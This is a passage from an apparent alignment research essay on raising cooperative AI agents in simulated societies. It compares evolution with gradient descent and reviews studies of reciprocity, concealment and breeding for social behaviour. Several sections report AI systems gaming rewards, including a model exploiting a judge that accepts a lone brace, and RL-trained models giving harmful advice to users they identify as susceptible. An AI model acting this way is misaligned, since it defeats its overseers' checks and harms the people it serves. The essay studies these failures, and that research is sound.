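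In the comments on the post, one reader argued that inborn parental instincts in humans are quite simple, such as disliking the sound of crying and enjoying the smell of one's own baby. The reader said culture supplies most of the rest, so copying the instincts would not produce much of what people admire in parents. The author replied that parents look after their children's long-term happiness for some 25 years, even when this upsets the children in the short term, and that simple reactions would fail badly at this in the modern world. The reader also pointed out that raising one sufficiently intelligent agent might take weeks or months of computing, so thousands of generations would be impractical, and AGI would be close or already here by the time such an experiment was possible. The author conceded that the plan makes sense only if an interesting caring drive can appear in agents not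 much more capable than current ones.

Another commenter on *Recreating the caring drive* proposed skipping the experiment and telling a language model to love all humans as a parent loves its children. This would draw on a great deal of human writing about parenthood, but it would not show how the caring works or when it might stop, which the experiment is meant to find out.

### Training agents to share goals

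Softmax, an independent research lab, uses reinforcement learning to train agents in simple game-like worlds, where each agent has to find its role while the others do the same. The lab calls its aim "organic alignment", which its *Train, eval, test, repeat* defines as the process by which individuals learn to form larger wholes, as cells form organisms and people form societies. It wants to discover how agents learn when to share goals and how to divide up work. In a November 2025 interview listed by Softmax, Emmett Shear argued that people should treat AGI as a teammate rather than a tool.

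Shear accepts that this approach can fail, since every agent has to keep aligning itself with the others and any step can go wrong. He compares this failure to cancer, in which one part stops serving the whole, whereas alignment imposed from above fails more like a coup. Critics have asked whether the arrangement could survive if attacking were much easier than defending.

*Alignment ideas inspired by human virtue development* suggests games in which agents can deceive but win by being empathetic and honest, in the hope that they will come to value empathy and honesty for their own sake. Byrnes's argument about psychopaths is a direct objection, because an agent that is honest in order to win has learned only that honesty wins. *Combining Theory of Mind and Kindness for Self-Supervised Human-AI Alignment* (Hewson, 2024) comes closer to answering this objection by proposing to make kindness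 one of the agent's own aims and to give it the ability to model other minds.

### Evolution, design, learning and culture

The proposals divide the work among the four sources roughly as follows:

| Proposal | Evolution | Design | Learning | Culture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues | Competition that favors intelligence | A world with many agents | Responses to others who are also learning | Innovations that build on earlier ones |
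| Cannell | A working example in the brain | The drive for empowerment and the link to others' wishes | What others want | The simulated society's knowledge and beliefs |
| Byrnes | The human social drives to be copied | A reward function with similar drives | What others want and how to help them | Which norms to follow |
| *Recreating the caring drive* | Parental care as a model | The reward for the baby's survival, and later the rebuilt drive | The first version of the drive | Little or nothing |
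| Softmax | Cells and animal groups as models | The games and their rewards | When to share goals and which role to take | Roles learned from other agents |

In Cannell's and Byrnes's plans and in the caring-drive experiment, the final AI cares about others because people built it to. The three differ mainly in how the builders would learn what to build. Cannell would refine designs through repeated simulations, Byrnes would first work out how the human brain produces caring, and the caring-drive experiment would train an agent that cares and then examine its internal workings.

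## What the simulation record predicts for these proposals

Most of the agents that shared food, concealed it or ate their young evolved through selection, whereas the agents in the proposals would mostly learn through reinforcement learning or similar methods. Results from artificial life are therefore useful evidence about the proposals only if selection and training produce similar behavior under similar conditions.

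### From selection to gradient descent

Developers usually train neural networks by gradient descent. They measure the network's error, or loss. Then, unlike in selection, they calculate which small change to each connection would reduce the loss, and they make those changes.

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues against comparing human evolution with AI development. The "sharp left turn" is a predicted sudden jump in AI abilities that makes methods for controlling AI stop working, much as human abilities leapt ahead of biological evolution. Pope attributes the human leap to a peculiarity of evolution, which is that genes only set up a brain, and the brain then does its own learning. He estimates that a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. Most of this learning was lost at death until culture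 allowed people to pass some of it on. AI developers train the network itself, so they have no similar lost learning to recover. Pope concludes that we should stop citing evolution as evidence about AI once we understand why something happened in evolution and know that AI development lacks that cause.

*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that this standard would also rule out most other arguments from historical comparison. But the standard is reasonable when applied to one finding at a time. Most artificial life worlds also lack the peculiarity Pope describes. The Lausanne robots learned nothing during their lives, and selection acted directly on their connection strengths, which are also what gradient descent changes. Pope's objection applies better to Ackley and Littman's agents, which inherited goals and then learned.

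Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, proved that a simple form of evolution amounts to gradient descent plus random noise. Their scheme mutates one network slightly, keeps every mutation that lowers the loss, and keeps a harmful one with a probability that shrinks as the harm grows. Suppose that moving one connection to the right raises the loss by *g* per unit, and that mutations move it a small distance *σ* left or right with equal probability. The scheme always keeps the left move. It keeps the right move with a probability of about 1 − *βgσ*, where *β* sets how strict it is. The average movement is

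−½*σ* + ½*σ*(1 − *βgσ*) = −(*βσ*²/2) *g*

which is what gradient descent would do with a learning rate of *βσ*²/2. So even blind mutation follows the slope of whatever the experimenter measures. However, the proof covers a single network and a fixed loss. Whitelam and colleagues point out that more complicated evolutionary schemes do not reduce to simple gradient descent, and in a social world each agent's success also depends on what the others are doing.

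The finding that relatedness favors cooperation may not carry over to reinforcement learning. Suppose all agents run on one network that cooperates with probability *p* in the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. If evolution breeds them in groups of clones, a mutation changes both partners at once. Each then earns an average of 1 + 3*p* − *p*², which rises from 1 to 3 as *p* goes from 0 to 1, so selection favors cooperation. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each agent's moves only with that agent's own reward and treats the partner's behavior as fixed. Defecting then earns *p* + 1 more points on average, so training reduces *p* even though the partners are identical. Rewarding both agents for their combined score fixes this, since cooperating raises the total from 5 to 6 if the partner cooperates and from 2 to 5 if it defects. Clones evolved to signal honestly even when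 the Lausanne researchers selected the best individuals, but copies trained by reinforcement learning may need a shared score.

Selection and reinforcement learning may also differ in how readily they find exploits. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) trained language models by making 30 randomly altered copies at each step, scoring them, and moving the model toward the changes that scored well. When the goal was concise answers, reinforcement learning tended to exploit the reward unless a penalty was added, while the evolutionary method did not. Qiu and colleagues explain that their method improves the average score of many similar models, which is harder to raise with an exploit that works only for one exact setting of the model's parameters. The difference does not seem to be due only to weaker optimization, since the method raised one model's accuracy on an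 arithmetic puzzle from 10% to 60.5%, compared with 32.5% for the best reinforcement learning run. Selection in artificial life usually copies the best individuals instead of averaging over many similar ones, so this protection may not apply there.

The predictions below therefore rest on mechanisms that both processes share, mainly that more highly rewarded behavior becomes more common and that behavior must occur before it can be rewarded.

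### Honesty among copies, concealment among rivals

If copies of one network receive a shared score, training should favor honest signals within the group. Colonies of clones in Lausanne evolved such signals, and hide-and-seek teams with a shared reward learned to divide up work. The prediction would be wrong if copies regularly misled one another after long training on a task where accurate signals would raise their shared score. A lack of signals would not refute it, because communication can fail to start for other reasons. The prediction doesn't cover how copies treat outsiders. In hide-and-seek, for example, hiders walled in their opponents.

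Dissimilar agents that are scored individually should learn to conceal information that rivals could use to take something scarce. Unrelated robots selected individually did this by keeping their lights off near the food. Language-model agents may start out honest because of their earlier training, so a test should track how their messages change. Agents whose messages rivals cannot read, like the Lausanne robots that could not see blue light, would be a good baseline. The prediction fails if readable messages remain at least as informative as unreadable ones throughout training.

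### Reciprocity usually needs help

Foraging robots did not evolve reciprocity until André and Nolfi deliberately bred it. Agents that learn during their lives might find it more easily, since they can survive clumsy attempts. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents to play 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, each for its own reward. An agent played half its games against another learner and half against simple fixed strategies chosen at random. It had to work out which kind of partner it had from the partner's moves.

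These agents learned to cooperate. When they trained only against another learner, they ended up defecting, and the same happened when the researchers told them who their partner was. Weis and colleagues traced the cooperation to a surprising chain of causes, and tested each link separately:

1. Meeting varied partners teaches an agent to adapt to its partner within a game.
2. An adaptable agent is open to extortion, because a partner can choose its moves so that giving in becomes the best response.
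3. Two agents that try to extort each other push each other toward cooperation.

This counts against the strong claim that designers must reward reciprocity directly. But the researchers supplied the mixture of partners, and cooperation disappeared without it. The narrower prediction is that reciprocity will rarely arise among agents that start without training on human text, earn individual rewards and meet only one another. That prediction would be refuted if agents learned under those conditions to cooperate with cooperators and refuse defectors.

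Language models can already describe reciprocity, but giving them a longer record of their partner's behavior does not reliably make them cooperate. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), Meta's Llama 4 Scout played a trust game without reasoning before it answered. It cooperated about 10% of the time with no record of past rounds, 54% with one round, and 10% again with 80 rounds. In another dilemma, the same model cooperated almost every time with any length of history, so the effect depends on the game.

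### Which loopholes agents find

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) shows that agents find a loophole in their world only under a certain condition, whereas the case reports suggest they will find any loophole. The researchers trained a small language model on math problems and used another language model to judge its answers. Some judges accepted nonsense, such as a lone opening brace or the words "Thought process:". Before starting reinforcement learning, the researchers taught the model to produce 14 such patterns occasionally, at different rates.

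The pattern that the model exploited first was the one with the highest "exposure", meaning the expected number of rewarded uses per training step:

exposure = responses per step × how often the pattern occurs × how often the judge accepts it

Suppose the model gives 256 responses per step. A pattern that makes up 2% of them and that the judge accepts 60% of the time has an exposure of about 3.1 (256 × 0.02 × 0.6). A pattern that makes up 0.5% and that the judge accepts 90% of the time has an exposure of about 1.2. The first should therefore take over sooner, even though the judge accepts it less often. In the 12 main runs where exploitation occurred, the pattern exploited first had the highest exposure every time, but the highest acceptance rate only six times.

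The same two factors matter in evolution, where a mutant must first appear and then benefit from its mutation. Tierra's first parasite needed only one flipped bit, whereas an efficient reciprocator needed about 15 changes at once. Lyu and colleagues found no exploitation within 300 steps when they skipped the preparatory teaching, because the original model almost never produced the patterns. Even with the teaching, exploitation occurred only on hard problems, where correct answers were rare and a successful trick stood out.

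We should therefore expect agents to exploit a loophole if they sometimes stumble on it and it benefits them more than their usual behavior. A clear counterexample would be a world with a planted loophole that agents occasionally used early on, benefited from each time, and still did not adopt after long training.

Two other studies are consistent with this prediction. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), which tests language models that use software tools, links reinforcement learning to substantially higher rates of exploitation on identical tasks. This comparison between models is weaker evidence than a test with a planted loophole, because the models may differ in other ways. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning did not correct such failures in simple grid worlds, and attributes them to an imperfect score, regardless of the details of training.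 In a developmental approach, a simulated society therefore needs as much checking as a written reward, because its rules on birth, property and punishment also determine which behavior is rewarded.

### Whether social habits carry over

Agents in a thin world, where they can do little to or for one another, should develop only a narrow range of social behavior. In the large grid worlds, agents could help a neighbor mainly by not attacking it. Agents in hide-and-seek could do more, but the skills they learned transferred poorly to new tasks. The prediction would fail if agents trained without human text learned to help in a thin world and then, with no further training, also helped in a different world where helping required quite different actions.

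*You Only Align Once* (Hsing, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that one trained language model agent can make a group much more cooperative. The experiments used the Red-Black Game, in which two teams of five play a repeated prisoner's dilemma and each team votes on its move. The researchers trained a smaller model to imitate cooperative arguments that a larger model had generated for the game. One trained agent among four untrained teammates raised cooperation from 24.8% to 62.2%. When the trained agent could vote but not argue, cooperation was only 38%.

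They then moved the trained model to Sugarscape, a world where 100 agents need both sugar and spice and have to trade for whichever they lack. They told all the agents to exploit others. Agents running on the trained model completed 91.5% of their trades, compared with 21.6% for the untrained model, and 85% avoided starvation, compared with 13%.

This shows that cooperative habits can persist in a new world and even under hostile instructions. It doesn't refute the prediction about thin worlds, because the model had already been trained on text about trade and fairness and had learned cooperation by imitation. The Sugarscape test also doesn't show whether these habits extend to new kinds of partners, because all 100 agents in the trained population ran on the same trained model. Hsing and colleagues suggest that training gave the agents a disposition that reshapes their beliefs, but the agents'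 self-rated leaning toward altruism moved by only 0.046 on a scale from −1 to 1.

Changing who an agent interacts with can affect its behavior more than changing its environment. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, trained 11 language models to please simulated users. Half of the users approved of short-sighted advice, and the models could identify them from descriptions or writing style. Models learned to give these users more harmful responses. For example, one encouraged an aspiring fashion model to take up smoking but suggested healthier ways to relax to a cautious new parent. Testing it only with cautious users would have missed the harmful advice.

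Larger models showed less of this selective harm when they played a therapist (correlation −0.84), but more when they gave general advice (0.81) or discussed politics (0.72). Eshuijs and colleagues traced the reversal to details of the setup, such as the role the model played and how openly the prompt revealed the user's weakness. Most existing safety benchmarks did not predict which models would become harmful.

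### Agents raised among copies and then placed with humans

Suppose a lab trains 100 copies of one network in a simulated village and rewards each for the village's total food supply. The copies learn to share food and report it honestly. The lab then deploys one copy to work with people.

Within the village, at least three rules would have produced the same good behavior:

| What the agent learned | With a copy | With a human who can repay | With a human who cannot repay |
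|---|---|---|---|
| Help anyone in need | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| Help those who resemble you | Helps | Does not help | Does not help |
| Help those who help you | Helps | Helps | Stops helping |

We cannot tell from the village's records which rule the agent learned, because every partner was similar and able to repay. Hamilton's rule does not settle the question either. Since the agent and a human have zero relatedness, the rule predicts what further selection would favor, but not how an already trained network will treat an unfamiliar partner. The agent might keep helping because nothing in training taught it to discriminate between partners.

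Further training could change this. When André and Nolfi put robots that helped everyone into populations of unrelated robots, selection quickly reduced the helping. If the lab keeps training the agent for its own success or its users' approval, the rewards that sustained sharing in the village will be gone.

Unequal power also weakens reciprocity. Between equals, cooperating in the repeated prisoner's dilemma pays when the probability *w* of another round is above one half. Suppose a weaker partner's retaliation costs the agent only a fraction *k* as much. The agent can expect *w*/(1 − *w*) more rounds of retaliation, so cooperating pays only when

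*w* > 1/(1 + *k*)

If *k* is 0.1, *w* must be above 0.91, and if the human cannot retaliate, no value of *w* is high enough. Weis and colleagues found a similar danger in the agents they trained. Two extorting agents pushed each other toward cooperation, but an extorting agent took the larger share from a partner that adapted without pushing back.

Even a well-disposed agent could misunderstand people. Copies of an agent can settle on arbitrary conventions, as when some robot colonies lit up at the food and others at the poison. A newcomer would not know which convention applied. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes two training methods that address this. Other-Play discourages arbitrary conventions, and Fictitious Co-Play trains an agent with partners at different stages of learning. Both should make an agent easier to work with, but neither gives it a reason to care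 about its partner.

To learn more before involving people, the lab could pair the agent with weaker agents that look different from it and can never repay it, first without further training and then with it. The simulation record predicts that helping will decline during training if only the agent's own success earns reward. Steady helping throughout training would count against this prediction.

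The lab could also put such weak agents in the village from the start and include their welfare in the shared score. This seems like a sensible improvement, and it resembles the proposed experiment with a "mother" and a "baby" agent. But the designers would then be specifying whose welfare counts, which a developmental approach was supposed to make unnecessary.

### What designers can breed

Supporters of these proposals can reply, with good reason, that designers don't have to accept whatever a simulated society produces. Designers can choose the partners, the rewards and the level of selection, and breed behavior that free evolution did not find. André and Nolfi did this with their Reciprocator, and Cannell's plan relies on human judges to pick the best designs.

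Animal breeding supports the reply. Prosocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection*, written by an advocate of group selection, describes an experiment in which the animal breeder William Muir tried to raise egg production in caged hens. When he bred from the most productive hen in each cage, production fell, because those hens were aggressive and had suppressed their cagemates' laying. When he bred from all the hens in the most productive cages, the birds became peaceful and production rose by 160% in six generations. The hens in a cage were sisters under both methods, so relatedness alone cannot explain the difference. *Experimental studies of group selection* (2000) mentions similar reversals in which selecting individual plants for large leaves produced smaller leaves, and selecting individual beetles for a high emigration rate lowered the rate.

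Goodnight (2005) reports in *Multilevel selection* that all of the dozen laboratory studies of group selection he lists found a significant response, usually stronger than classical models would suggest. He thinks one reason is that selecting whole groups can act on how individuals affect one another, which selection between individuals largely does not. This is good evidence that designers could breed for social behavior.

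However, one of the experiments he reviews suggests that such behavior can depend on particular partners. Goodnight kept two species of flour beetle together and selected whole communities for population size or for how many beetles emigrated. When he separated the species, the differences he had bred disappeared. When he paired a selected species with an unselected strain of the other, the differences in emigration came back, but those in population size did not. An agent bred to get along with its simulated companions might likewise get along less well with humans.

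Breeders can also get something other than what they intended. *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism* (Yudkowsky, 2007) uses Wynne-Edwards's theory of restrained breeding as a warning. Restraint leaves more food for everyone, including those who breed freely, so it spreads only if the benefits go mainly to others who restrain themselves. In a simulation Yudkowsky cites, altruists and selfish individuals coexisted when altruism reduced fitness by 3% and groups had 25 members. Doubling either number let selfishness take over. Yudkowsky thinks biologists overlooked such problems because they started from an outcome they found beautiful and then looked for a reason nature would produce it.

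The biologist Michael Wade later created the missing conditions in a laboratory by selecting whole populations of flour beetles for population size. *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor* reports that after nine rounds, populations selected for large size averaged 178 beetles and those selected for small size averaged 20. Yudkowsky writes that the beetles in the small populations had evolved to eat eggs and larvae, "especially female larvae", rather than learning restraint.

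Wade's own results were more varied. Some of the small populations did have more cannibalism than unselected ones, but others developed more slowly or produced fewer eggs. His paper doesn't seem to support the detail about female larvae. Lower egg production is fairly close to what the early group selectionists had hoped for. The experiment is still a good warning, because Wade selected only for small population size, and different populations reached it in different ways, including cannibalism.

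The same could happen with a simulated village. If designers kept the villages with the fewest recorded fights, they might get agents that settled disputes peacefully, but they might also get agents that avoided one another, fought where fights weren't recorded, or killed weaker rivals before a fight could start. Muir's score worked better because attacking cagemates, the most obvious harmful strategy, reduced the cage's egg total.

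Cannell's judges could watch the agents and inspect their thoughts rather than relying only on a score. For this to help, they would need to find out how each successful population had achieved its score, as Wade did when he measured cannibalism, egg production and development time separately.
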